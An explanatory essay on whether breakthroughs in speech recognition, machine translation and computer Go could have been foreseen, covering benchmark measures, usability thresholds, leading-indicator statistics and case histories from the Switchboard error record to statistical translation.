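# What preceded breakthroughs in long-stalled AI capabilities such as speech recognition, translation and Go

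## What counts as a stall, a breakthrough and a leading indicator

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) spent decades trying to get computers to turn spoken words into text (speech recognition), translate between written languages (machine translation) and play the East Asian board game Go well (computer Go). In each field, the best systems hardly improved for years, or improved too slowly for outsiders to notice, and then within a few years became useful to ordinary people or stronger than any human player.

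Since the 1990s, laboratories have compared their speech recognition systems on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations between strangers. According to *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015), the error rate was 43% for a good recogniser in 1995, 19.3% for Cambridge University's system in 2000 and 8.0% for IBM's own in 2015. A year later, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported 5.8% for Microsoft's system, against 5.9% for professional transcribers. Knowledge at Wharton reported that the leader of the Microsoft team credited deep learning with reaching parity "after 20 years". Go changed more abruptly. In October 2015 the program AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0. People had thought a win over a professional was at least ten years away, according to *Mastering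 the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). Translation's record is less clear, partly because its measure is worse.

Could anyone have seen these changes coming, and from what signs? The answer has some practical value because governments and AI companies would like similar warning before AI systems become good at hacking or at helping people make biological weapons.

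A stall here means a period of years in which the best score on the accepted measure of a capability hardly moves. A breakthrough is a rise that takes a capability from not useful, or clearly below human level, to useful or above human level within a few years. Human level is hard to measure. For years people cited 4% as the human error rate on Switchboard, but Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, traced that number to a "personal communication" with no data behind it. Microsoft measured 5.9% by adding the recordings to a transcription firm's ordinary weekly work. IBM used several transcribers and many listening passes and got 5.1%, a human error rate that Microsoft's 2016 system had not yet matched.

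### The measures

Word error rate, the standard score for speech recognition, is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn off the kitchen lights" and the transcript reads "turn of the kitchen light please", two words are wrong and one is added, out of five spoken, so the word error rate is 60%. The rate can exceed 100% because a system can add any number of words. Every error counts the same, whether or not it changes the meaning.

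Translation has no single right answer, which makes scoring harder. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU* (2002), took word error rate as their model and devised a score based on overlap with human translations. A program counts how many of the candidate's single words, word pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in one or more reference translations. Each reference word can match only so often, so that a "translation" consisting of the word "the" seven times scores 2/7 on single words against a reference with two of them, and not 7/7. BLEU is then

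BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ to p₄ are the four match rates and B is a penalty below 1 for output shorter than the references. The scale runs from 0 to 1, but 1 is not what a good translator gets. In the original tests a human translator scored 0.35 against four references and only 0.26 against two, while three commercial programs scored between 0.05 and 0.09 against the same two.

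A flat BLEU curve is weak evidence that translation has stopped improving, especially when someone is trying a new approach. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) compared BLEU with human ratings and found that a gain of one or two points (on a scale of 0 to 100) matched a real improvement only about half the time. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) cites evidence that BLEU underrates programs that do not use phrase statistics, the dominant method of the 2000s.

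For Go the usual measure is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

which gives 64% for a lead of 100 points, 76% for 200 and 91% for 400, or about ten games in eleven. Only differences mean anything, and only among players who meet each other or share opponents. Go players also have ranks, which run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan to 7 dan for strong amateurs, with a separate dan scale for professionals. One amateur rank is worth roughly one free move at the start. On the scale that Silver and colleagues used, one amateur dan is about 230 Elo points, or a 79% chance of winning.

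In all three fields, the change came with neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a sound, a sentence or a board position as a list of numbers and turns it into a prediction through layers of simple arithmetic. To train the network, a program compares its prediction on an example with the known answer, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this millions of times. A "deep" network has many layers. One of AlphaGo's networks had 13, and after training on 30 million positions from human games, it predicted the expert's next move 57% of the time.

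### Three explanations of a sudden crossing

In a breakthrough, the skill itself may have jumped. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology, calls such a jump a discontinuity and measures it in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of computer chess, where the best rating jumped in 2007 by a little over five years' worth of progress. Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare in any technology, and the group had verified only about five.

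Alternatively, the skill may have grown smoothly and passed a usability threshold, the level at which people start to rely on a system for a given purpose. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that improve a little every year until, one year, they can reach the next island. But it argues against putting much weight on this explanation, because if a great reward waits just beyond some level, people will spend heavily to get there, and the spending offsets most of the sudden gain. AI Impacts admits that this argument is theoretical and has little evidence behind it. If it holds, money and staff should pour in before a threshold as well as after it, which would make them worth watching.

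The remaining possibility is a sharp rise in inputs, meaning data, compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a system) and people. The blogger srconstantin, reviewing trends across several fields, concluded that in games "you get out what you put in". AlphaGo gives a rough measure of how much playing strength extra hardware adds. Its large version ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, more than twenty times the hardware of its small version, which ran on 48 and 8. The large version won 77% of their games, which by the Elo formula is a lead of about 210 points, a little less than one amateur dan.

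These explanations overlap. srconstantin describes a jump in chess ratings in 2008, much like the one AI Impacts date to 2007, and links it to a jump in hardware. A new method may also matter mainly because it lets added inputs, such as data, improve performance. According to CIO Australia's *Future of mobile, IoT driven by speech recognition*, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said that neural networks "just keep on getting better" with more data, and that this was why they overtook older methods. Xiong and colleagues remark that the basic structures of their networks had been known for a long time, which counts against invention as the sole explanation.

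Each explanation implies a different pattern when the scores are plotted. If skill jumped, the score should jump when plotted against the date, even after allowing for inputs. If more compute or data caused the improvement, the score should rise smoothly against those inputs and look sudden only against the date. If the capability crossed a threshold, the score rises smoothly on both plots and only the number of users jumps. The choice of scale can make these plots misleading. srconstantin first wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing down, then withdrew the claim because accuracy cannot pass 100% and so has to flatten. On a logarithmic scale of errors, the same results improved in a roughly straight line from 2010 to 2016, with a jump in 2012.

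### The arithmetic of a threshold

Suppose that a person speaks a command to a phone and that a single wrong word spoils it. If the word error rate is w and errors fall independently, the phone gets a ten-word command entirely right with probability (1 − w)^10. (This treats w as the chance of getting each word wrong, which is slightly off, since word error rate also counts added words.)

| Word error rate | 3 words all right | 10 words all right | 20 words all right |
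|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 42% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 12% |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 36% |
| 2% | 94% | 82% | 67% |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 82% |

At a 25% error rate, cutting the rate by one percentage point adds less than one point to the share of perfect ten-word commands. At 5%, the same cut adds nearly seven points. So users barely notice the same amount of technical progress early on, but it is obvious to them later. This effect is also relevant to the dispute over "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear all at once as language models grow.

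However, it does not produce a breakthrough on its own. If the error rate starts at 40% and halves every five years, the share of perfect ten-word commands rises from under 1% to 11%, 35%, 60% and then 78%. The steepest part, from 11% to 60%, takes a decade. Applying the formula to the Switchboard figures gives 0.4% for 1995, 12% for 2000, 43% for 2015 and 55% for 2016. Telephone chat is harder than commands, so these levels are too low for commands, but the pattern matters more here. A system goes from useless to useful in a few years only if the error rate falls unusually fast or users change their habits at one particular level of accuracy.

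Ng believed that they do. At 95% accuracy, he said, people barely use speech recognition, and "99 per cent is a game changer". In the table, that improvement raises the share of ten-word messages arriving intact from 60% to 90%, which makes his claim plausible for dictation. Munteanu, Penn and colleagues (2006), in *Measuring the acceptable word error rate of machine-generated webcast transcripts*, had people answer questions about recorded lectures using transcripts of varying quality. Performance fell linearly as the error rate rose, and transcripts with up to 25% errors were acceptable. Search works with even more errors. In the experiments in *Indexing and Search of Multimodal Information*, error rates of up to 25% made no significant difference to finding the right recording, and search still worked well at 50%. Speech recognition therefore has no single threshold, and a system could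 have been good enough for searching archives many years before it was good enough for writing a text message.

Errors also cluster by speaker, which violates the independence assumption. On Switchboard, Stolcke and Droppo found an average machine error rate of 6.1% per speaker, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. On CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives, the average was 11.8% and the standard deviation 6.1 points, excluding two background speakers with error rates of 37.5% and 64.7%. The speakers who were hard for the machine were mostly hard for people as well. Suppose half the users have a 2% error rate and half have 18%. The average is 10%, for which the formula gives 35% perfect commands, but the real figure is 48%, because the first half get 82% and the second half 14%. The first group would have started using the product years before the second, so clustering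 spreads a threshold out over time. Some errors also matter less than others. Many of the most common errors in that study involved words like "a", "and" and "it", and a phone can often carry out a command despite them.

The same reasoning applies to Go, where the public notices match results. Suppose games are independent and a program gains 115 Elo points a year on a champion whose strength stays fixed. When the program is 230 points behind, it has a 21% chance of winning any one game but only a 7% chance of winning a best-of-five match. After two years of this steady progress, the match is even, and after four, the program has a 93% chance of winning it.

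### What a leading indicator must show

A leading indicator is something observable that changes before the breakthrough and would have changed a careful observer's forecast. Its value depends on its lead time, hit rate and false-alarm rate. Lead time is the time between the indicator's first appearance and the breakthrough. The hit rate is the share of breakthroughs that it preceded, and the false-alarm rate is the share of cases without a breakthrough in which it appeared anyway. All three require a stated period. In 2010 the journalist Matt Thompson forecast that automatic transcription would become "fast, free, and decent" in the near future, according to Scientific American's *When Will Speech-Recognition Software Finally Be Good Enough?* He described a usability threshold well, but nobody can score his forecast as a hit or a false alarm because it had no date.

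The hit rate and the false-alarm rate combine in a simple way:

odds after the sign = odds before × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies this rule to mass surveillance, where real targets are so rare that most of the people a good detector flags are innocent. Breakthroughs may be rare enough to cause the same problem. Suppose, for illustration, that one in twenty stalled capabilities breaks through in any five-year period, and that a sign precedes 90% of breakthroughs. If the sign also appears in 35% of the other cases, seeing it raises the chance of a breakthrough from 5% to 12%. If it appears in 81% of them, the chance rises only to 5.5%.

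Those two false-alarm rates are real figures from ecology, where researchers have spent years looking for signs that a lake or an animal population is about to collapse. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings set two tests to catch 90% of such collapses. On data from a chemostat, a vessel for growing microbes, the test that looked for rising variance gave false alarms 81% of the time, and the test based on an explicit model did so 35% of the time. Requiring a stronger signal would reduce false alarms but miss more collapses.

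Three case histories of speech, translation and Go can supply lead times and something like a hit rate, but not a false-alarm rate, because all three are breakthroughs. Picking cases by their outcome also biases the evidence, as Boettiger and Hastings (2012) demonstrated by simulation in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*. They simulated 1,000 populations under constant conditions, so that any collapse was due to chance, and 266 collapsed. The standard warning signs showed up more often in those 266 than in the runs as a whole. A population that collapses by chance does so through a run of bad luck, which looks like a trend in hindsight. Something similar could easily happen in the history of technology. When a method succeeds, historians look for the early papers that reported promising small results, but few people go back to equally promising papers on a method that failed.

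Research on financial crashes shows that a warning sign can also appear when no event follows. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a study of stock markets, reports that variability rose before every known crash, but also in seven episodes when no crash followed. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of system that show warning signs all the time and never undergo a transition. In AI, the obvious candidate for such a constant sign is the falling price of computing. Prices fell during both stalls and breakthroughs, so as a yes-or-no sign, falling prices have a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100% each and don't change the estimated odds of a breakthrough.

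## Speech recognition: the stall of the 2000s and the switch to deep neural networks

From the 1980s until about 2010, nearly all leading speech recognisers shared one basic design, which Huang, Baker and Reddy describe in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (2014). Neural networks at first replaced only one part of that design. This helps explain why the field seemed stuck and why it changed so quickly once the new part worked.

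### How the older systems worked

The program first cuts a recording into overlapping slices called frames. Each frame covers about 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10, so a second of speech gives about 100 frames. It then turns each frame into a list of numbers, typically 39, that describe how much energy the sound has at different pitches and how that energy is changing.

Next, the program scores each frame against every speech sound in its inventory. Engineers call these sounds phones (the "t" in "top" is one) and usually split each phone into a beginning, a middle and an end, called states. Every state s has a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves:

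p(x | s) = c₁N₁(x) + c₂N₂(x) + … + c_K N_K(x)

Here x is the frame's list of numbers, each N is a bell curve with its own centre and width, and the weights c add up to 1. A high value means the frame resembles the training examples of that state.

A single frame is too short to identify reliably, so a hidden Markov model links the frames together. It holds the probability of staying in the current state for another frame and the probability of moving on to the next one. The states are "hidden" because the program has only the sound to go on. An n-gram model then supplies the probability of each word given the one or two before it, which it gets by counting word sequences in a large body of text. This is how a recogniser can prefer "recognise speech" to "wreck a nice beach", which sounds almost the same. The program searches for the word sequence W with the highest value of

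p(sound | W) × P(W)

where the first factor comes from the mixtures and the Markov model, and the second from the n-gram model.

More training data helped all of these parts less and less, for different reasons. A Gaussian mixture can fit any pattern if it has enough bell curves, but *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) points out that it is inefficient when the data lie close to a curved surface. For example, a suitable formula can describe points near the surface of a sphere with a few numbers, while a mixture has to cover the whole surface with bell curves that each need their own training examples. Speech data probably lie close to such a surface, because a few moving parts in the mouth and throat produce speech.

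The Markov model, by contrast, wrongly assumes that each frame within a given state is independent of its neighbours, and more recordings cannot correct that assumption. For n-grams, a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion three-word sequences, while the text collection that Google released in 2006 had about one trillion words. Most of the possible sequences are nonsense, but many sensible ones never appear in the collection. Huang and colleagues note that text from the same kind of use helped most, so a recogniser for medical dictation gained little from more newspaper text.

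Roger Moore, a British speech researcher, estimated the combined effect in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems and Human Listeners* (2003), using published results from a system that transcribed broadcast news. The system's word error rate was 33.3% with one hour of training speech, 20.7% with 33 hours and 18.0% with 123 hours. Between 33 and 123 hours, each doubling of the data removed about 1.4 percentage points. At that pace, getting from 18% to zero would take almost 13 more doublings, for a total of roughly 800,000 hours. Moore himself estimated 600,000 to 800,000 hours from these results and 3 to 10 million hours from an earlier set.

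For comparison, Moore roughly estimated that a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours of speech and an 80-year-old about 150,000. A machine trained on 10,000 hours would still get 10% to 20% of words wrong, and one with no errors would need between 4 and 70 human lifetimes of speech. Even a 2% error rate would need about 300,000 hours on the same line, still more than a person hears in a lifetime. The zero-error figure is less realistic, because people make errors too and no real error curve runs straight down to zero. Moore concluded that the field needed a new approach that would "alter the slope", meaning that each extra hour of speech would reduce errors more.

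### The error record and its gaps

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for much of the research, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. Whenever systems became good at one task, the organisers added a harder one. They began with small vocabularies and restricted grammar, then moved to people reading from the Wall Street Journal, broadcast news, and finally telephone conversation. So the error rate on the newest task could stay high for years even as systems improved on every task. On broadcast news, the best error rate fell from 16.2% to 13.5% in a year (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998, *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results*). In the 1997 tests of telephone speech, the best systems still got 35% of words wrong on a second Switchboard collection and 54% on CallHome, a collection of calls between friends and relatives.

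| Year | Best word error rate | Telephone test |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 43% | Switchboard |
| 1997 | 35.1% | Switchboard-II |
| 2000 | 19.3% | Switchboard, 2000 test |
| 2004 | 15.2% | DARPA's EARS programme |
| 2005–2009 | no NIST test | |
| 2015 | 8.0% | Switchboard, 2000 test |
| 2016 | 5.8% | Switchboard, 2000 test |
| 2017 | 5.1% | Switchboard, 2000 test |

The early figures come from ISIP, a university speech laboratory, and the 2017 figure comes from Microsoft. The 2004 figure is the least reliable because it comes from a Slashdot comment, *Re:Too much too soon, or tackling wrong problem?* The commenter also says that DARPA ended the programme after that year's test and turned to foreign languages. This is consistent with NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, which lists tests on telephone conversation every year from 2002 to 2004 and only tests on meetings after that.

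Between 1995 and 2000, the error rate halved about every four years. Between 2000 and 2004, it fell by only a fifth, and at that pace halving takes nearly twelve years. Progress had slowed but not stopped, and error rates don't capture all of it. According to the same comment, many teams in 2004 matched their 2003 accuracy with about a tenth of the computing time. After 2004, the line is flat mostly because measurements are missing.

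If the slow pace of 2000–2004 had continued, the error rate would have reached about 8% in 2015, which is what IBM reported that year. It would have reached 5.8% around 2020, four years after Microsoft did. By this estimate, the jump equalled about four years of progress at the old pace, well short of the ten-year discontinuities that AI Impacts found to be rare. The estimate is uncertain because the slow pace is calculated from two scores on different recordings, and Moore's curve suggests that the old method would have slowed down further.

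### An obituary in 2010

In early May 2010 the writer Robert Fortner declared speech recognition dead in his essay *Rest in Peas*. He wrote that accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001" at about 80%, while people managed up to 98%, and that "adding data or computing power made no difference". DARPA had left the field, and Microsoft no longer had a project aimed at human-level recognition. Fortner thought computers would have to understand language before they could transcribe it, so speech recognition would have to wait for artificial intelligence and could not lead to it.

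The essay spread widely. The programmer Jeff Atwood repeated its claim of an 80% ceiling in Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, and added that his phone had just turned "balloon boy" into "blue boy". But he also described a man who read a poem to his computer in 2004 and got a garbled version back. When the man tried again in 2008, after five minutes of training, the software got all but two words right. That is only one user and one poem, but it is a rare before-and-after comparison from the supposedly flat years.

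One commenter at Coding Horror noted that the last point on the graph was more than eight years old and that Fortner had picked one series out of several on NIST's chart. Both complaints are fair. Fortner believed that NIST last tested conversational speech in 2002, but it also did so in 2003 and 2004, and the 2004 error rate of 15.2% is clearly better than his 20% limit. The commenter's objection to the logarithmic scale is weaker, because such a scale shows equal proportional gains as equal steps, and a flat line is also flat on a linear scale. Another reader at Coding Horror suspected a "punctuated equilibrium", in which a new technique brings large gains and then stagnation follows.

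People in the industry mostly cited products as evidence. Jeff Foley of Nuance, which sold Dragon dictation software, replied in a comment preserved in kmaclean's *Rest in Peas* (2010) that an accuracy figure means nothing until someone defines the task. He added that dictation into a close microphone did far better than 80%. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* remarked that Fortner had overlooked mobile phones, where voice search was spreading. Users discussing the essay in Slashdot's *Rest In Peas* (2010) disagreed about how well speech recognition worked on phones. One said Google's voice input was nearly perfect, while another said he got gibberish unless he put on an American accent. Both may well have been right, because recognition errors are concentrated among certain speakers.

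Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of the speech company SpeechCycle, came closest to predicting what happened next. In Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, he wrote that "some smart kid from a university somewhere will figure out a smarter recipe". A group at the University of Toronto had presented one a few months earlier.

Fortner was right that progress had slowed, that the main public funder had left and that the existing method would not reach human level by itself. Moore had said much the same seven years earlier, but he concluded that the method needed replacing. Fortner thought instead that the goal was out of reach until machines understood meaning. He focused on the wrong component, since the first large gains came from better scoring of sounds.

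### From the hybrids of the 1990s to the Toronto result

Speech recognition researchers were already using neural networks in the 1990s, when several groups built hybrids in which a small network with one hidden layer (units between input and output) replaced the Gaussian mixtures. ISIP describes one from a 1996 summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University that cut the word error rate from 64.9% to 59%. Three other projects at the workshop cut their error rates by only about one point each, but they started from much better systems and finished at between 45% and 54%.

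According to Hinton and colleagues, the computers and training methods of the time could not handle networks with many layers and large amounts of data, and networks with a single layer did not help enough to displace a mature technique. Neural networks were used mainly to supply extra inputs to Gaussian systems. The 1996 result would have been a poor sign of an approaching breakthrough, which came about fifteen years later.

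Two inputs, data and hardware, changed in the meantime. Voice search on phones sent recordings to central servers, so companies began to collect far more speech than any laboratory could. One reader at Coding Horror had heard that Google offered its free telephone directory service, GOOG-411, to gather training data. That is hearsay, but Huang and colleagues confirm that companies gained their competitive edge mostly by using the mass of data in the cloud to keep updating their models. The new hardware was the graphics processor, a chip designed for video games that does many simple calculations at once and suits neural networks well.

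In 2009 the Toronto group used such a chip on TIMIT, a small collection of sentences read aloud by Americans. The system in Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton's *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition* was trained on only about three hours of speech from 462 speakers. Its network took in 11 neighbouring frames at a time, or 429 numbers, and passed them through four layers of 2,048 units and one of 128. It output a probability for each of 183 states, three for each of 61 phones. The Markov model then processed these probabilities as before.

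Deep networks were hard to train from random initial weights, so the group trained theirs in two stages. First, they trained each layer in turn to model the patterns in its input, without labels identifying the sounds. Then they used the labels to train all the layers together in the ordinary way. On one graphics processor, a pass through the data took about 5 minutes in the first stage and 13 in the second.

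The best network got 23.0% of phones wrong, against 24.4% for the best earlier method in the group's comparison. The six earlier methods in the same table scored between 24.4% and 27.3%, with gaps of up to 0.8 points between one and the next, so a gain of 1.4 points was larger than usual but still modest. One of the six was a recurrent neural network at 26.1%. A footnote mentions another neural system at 21.48%, although it used a larger test set and different sound units. The effect of depth was more interesting than the overall score. A second layer cut the errors substantially, and the gains levelled off only at about four layers, more than the hybrids of the 1990s had tried.

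In 2010, *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine* (Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues, 2010) reported an error rate of 20.5% on TIMIT, which brought the total reduction in errors from the best earlier method to 16% in about a year. The same year, two Microsoft researchers joined a Toronto student to write *Investigation of Full-Sequence Training of Deep Belief Networks for Speech Recognition* (Mohamed, Yu and Deng, 2010), so a large company now had staff working on deep networks for speech recognition.

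### Real conversations and products

Results on TIMIT did not show whether the method would work on ordinary speech with a large vocabulary. Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft tested this in 2011, in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network on 309 hours of Switchboard calls, with more than 9,000 output states, compared with 183 in the Toronto work. Its word error rate on recorded telephone conversations was 18.5%, about a third lower than the 27.4% of a well-tuned Gaussian system trained on the same data.

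This would have been easy to miss in a chart of record scores, because 18.5% was worse than the best research systems had achieved in 2004 with many rounds of processing. The fair comparison is with a system of the same kind, and Hinton and colleagues list a Gaussian one that needed about 2,000 hours of speech to reach 18.6%. The network did as well with less than a sixth of the data, which was the sort of change Moore had called for.

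Researchers at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, who had often competed on the same tests, published a joint article in 2012. Three of the groups had tried deep networks on five large-vocabulary tasks. The networks did well on all five, though the size of the improvement varied widely. On 50 hours of broadcast news, the error rate fell only from 18.8% to 17.5%. For Google's voice input, a network trained on 5,870 hours had an error rate of 12.3%, compared with 16.0% for an older system trained on far more data. Success at several organisations and on several kinds of speech made a fluke or a lucky choice of test much less likely.

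By January 2014, Huang and colleagues were listing deep neural networks among the methods proven in the industry's leading products. Products therefore came at most four years after the first Toronto result and about two and a half years after the Switchboard result. One reason for the speed is that the network fitted into the existing pipeline. It replaced the Gaussian mixtures, while the Markov model, the word statistics and the search program stayed in place. The old system also prepared the training data by marking which state each frame belonged to.

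### The parity claim and its critics

Several more years of such additions led to Microsoft's claim of human parity in 2016. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, a plain deep network got 13.4% of words wrong on Switchboard. Adding information about each speaker lowered the error rate to 11.5%, and training on whole sequences of sounds lowered it further to 10.2%. With the same additions, a convolutional network, which reuses the same small pattern detectors across time and pitch, reached 8.5%. Combining several networks and replacing part of the n-gram model with neural language models brought the rate below 6%.

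Microsoft's human error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard came from commercial transcribers working in two passes on short clips. Their error rate on CallHome was 11.3%, and the machine did slightly better on both. Xiong and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which very careful transcribers disagreed with each other on 4.1% to 4.5% of words, and quick ones on 9.6%. So the machine had matched good commercial work, but not the best that people can do. Microsoft later changed the paper's title to *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* and described the human figure as the error rate for "commercial bulk transcription".

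Awni Hannun (2017) raised a broader objection in *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved*. The Switchboard test consists of 40 conversations between native English speakers, with little noise and a separate microphone for each person. Most of those speakers also appear in the training recordings. Hannun argued that machines did much worse with accents, background noise and people talking over each other, and that their mistakes changed the meaning more often. He added that the record-setting systems could not yet be used in a product, because some of the networks had to wait until the speaker had finished and combining networks took too much computing. Phones had been using deep networks for years before the parity result, but the parity system was too slow to run on one.

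Ordinary recordings supported his view for a while. Language Log's *The right boot of the warner of the baron* (2019) reports that a freely available recogniser got 47.7% of the words wrong in a recording of someone describing a picture, and transcribed "cookie" as "kakakew".

Noise was once a weakness of speech recognisers too. *Effect of speech-intrinsic variations on human and automatic recognition of spoken phonemes* found that a recogniser matched human listeners only when the speech was 15 decibels louder relative to the noise, or about 30 times more powerful. By 2025 the best systems had closed this gap for English. AlphaGalileo's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* reports that one version of OpenAI's Whisper did better than human listeners. On CallHome, HyperAI's *Speech Recognition On Switchboard Callhome* lists a word error rate of 8.3%, compared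 with 11.3% for Microsoft's transcribers.

Speech recognition is still less accurate on difficult speech. CodeSOTA's *Speech Recognition*, an undated survey of the leading systems, reports word error rates below 5% on clean English and two to three times higher on noisy, accented and multilingual speech. It also lists switching languages mid-sentence as an unsolved problem. In the AlphaGalileo report, the researcher Eleanor Chodroff says considerable challenges remain in almost all languages other than English.

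The winning version of Whisper was trained on over 4 million hours of speech, and the default version on about 650,000. Both figures fall within the range Moore gave in 2003. This is partly a coincidence, since he was extrapolating from a different method on a different task, and Microsoft had matched commercial transcribers on Switchboard with far less data. But he was right about roughly how much data machines would need to do well on almost any English speech, and that Gaussian mixtures would not get there by themselves.

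### What a careful reader could have inferred in 2010

A reader of Fortner's essay in May 2010 could have found Moore's paper and the first Toronto result, and seen that voice search was spreading. Moore's paper and the spread of voice search were enough to reject the word "dead", because Moore's curve still sloped downwards and people were already relying on speech recognition for short searches and commands.

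They gave little indication of when a better method would arrive, and the TIMIT result was weak evidence on its own. Earlier methods had also set records on TIMIT, yet Gaussian mixtures remained standard in practice. Suppose, as before, that one stalled field in twenty breaks through within five years and that a record on a small test precedes 90% of breakthroughs. If half of the other stalled fields also produce such a record, seeing one raises the chance of a breakthrough only from 5% to about 9%.

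By December 2010, the gain on TIMIT had nearly tripled and a major company had joined the work. If only one in ten of the other stalled fields shows that combination, the chance rises to about 32%. These rates are guesses, but they show why a second, larger result and the company's involvement should have moved a forecast much more than the first paper did.

Public funding was a misleading guide to the field's prospects. DARPA stopped funding work on English telephone speech five years before the Toronto result, and someone who judged the field by that budget would have agreed with Fortner. Meanwhile, the companies had commercial reasons to collect recordings whether or not a better method appeared, so the recordings were a poor sign of when the breakthrough would come, although they help explain why it spread so fast. Strong evidence on ordinary speech came only with the Switchboard result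 of 2011, about five years before the parity claim.

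## Machine translation: from word statistics to neural networks

Public funding was an even worse guide to future progress in machine translation. The US government withdrew most of its money in the 1960s, about fifty years before programs approached the quality of human translators. In between, researchers changed their basic method twice.

### Hand-written rules and the ALPAC report

The first translation programs looked up each word in a dictionary and then applied rules that linguists had written by hand, such as moving a French adjective in front of its noun. They could not reliably translate ambiguous words. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example "The box was in the pen", where a program has to know the usual sizes of boxes, writing pens and playpens to pick the right meaning of "pen". Linguists could add a rule for each such case, but there were too many cases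 to cover them all.

By 1964, the US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Authority had programs of this kind in regular use. The translations were poor, but they were already good enough for the many readers who only wanted the gist quickly. The sponsors had hoped for more and set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee. The committee concluded in its report, ALPAC (1966), that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" and recommended machine aids for human translators instead.

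In *ALPAC*, the historian Hutchins (1996) writes that the report ended substantial US funding for some twenty years and made an interest in machine translation "almost shameful". In a general history, *Machine Translation*, he puts the gap at a decade and describes a revival in the 1980s with new rule-based designs. The committee was right that no breakthrough was near, but it probably helped to cause the stall it predicted, because its advice left few Americans looking for a different method.

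### Learning from the Canadian parliament

The different method came from speech recognition. In 1990 Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM, several of them speech researchers, proposed to treat a French sentence as an English one that had been garbled in transmission, an idea known as the noisy channel. Given the French sentence f, the program searches for the English sentence e with the highest value of

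P(e) × P(f | e)

Speech recognisers used the same formula, with sound in place of French. The first factor is the probability of the English sentence on its own, and the second is the probability of the French sentence as its translation.

"J'ai faim" literally means "I have hunger". Suppose that P(f | e) is 0.1 for "I have hunger" and only 0.01 for "I am hungry", which matches the French less closely word for word. If "I am hungry" is a thousand times as common in English, its product P(e) × P(f | e) is still a hundred times higher, so the program picks it.

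To estimate P(f | e), the IBM group used the debates of the Canadian parliament, which are published in English and French. The program starts by treating each French word in a sentence as equally likely to match any English word in the paired sentence. Because "maison" and "house" often appear together, the program raises the probability of that match, which leaves less for "maison" and "the". Further passes through the text improve the estimates. In 1990 the group tested this method on 73 new sentences with a small vocabulary, and 48% of the translations were acceptable. By 1993 it was training on about 1.8 million sentence pairs. In US government tests of the early 1990s, IBM's system produced more fluent English than Systran, the leading rule-based program, but conveyed less of the meaning.

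Around 2003, researchers began translating phrases instead of single words. A phrase here is any run of words that often has the same translation. A phrase-based program can store "J'ai faim" and "I am hungry" as a pair. It splits a new sentence into known phrases, tries different translations and orders, and again uses P(e) to choose among the results.

P(e) depends only on text in the target language, which the web supplies in huge amounts. Google exploited this and in 2005 came first in NIST's tests of translation from Arabic and Chinese. Two years later, Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google described word-sequence models trained on up to two trillion words. On their smaller collections, each doubling of the text added roughly half a BLEU point. On the largest, taken from the general web, it added only 0.15, a flattening like that of Moore's curve for speech. At that rate, one more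 BLEU point would take almost seven doublings, or about a hundred times as much text.

### Whether progress flattened before 2014

Harder test texts hid most of the progress in machine translation between 2007 and 2012 at WMT, a yearly contest that academics have run since 2006. In seven language directions, the best entries averaged 25.6 BLEU points in 2007 and 27.7 in 2012, but each contest used new texts. *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2014) ran a single then-current system on both sets. The system scored 41.5 on the 2007 texts and 30.0 on the 2012 texts.

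The group also paid online workers to rate translations from 0 to 100, and discarded the ratings of anyone who could not tell a normal translation from a deliberately damaged one. After correction for difficulty, the best systems had gained 10.4 points in fluency and 10.3 in adequacy (how much of the meaning comes across) in five years. Czech-to-English systems gained more than 20 points on both measures, while English-to-German systems gained 2.9 points in adequacy and none in fluency.

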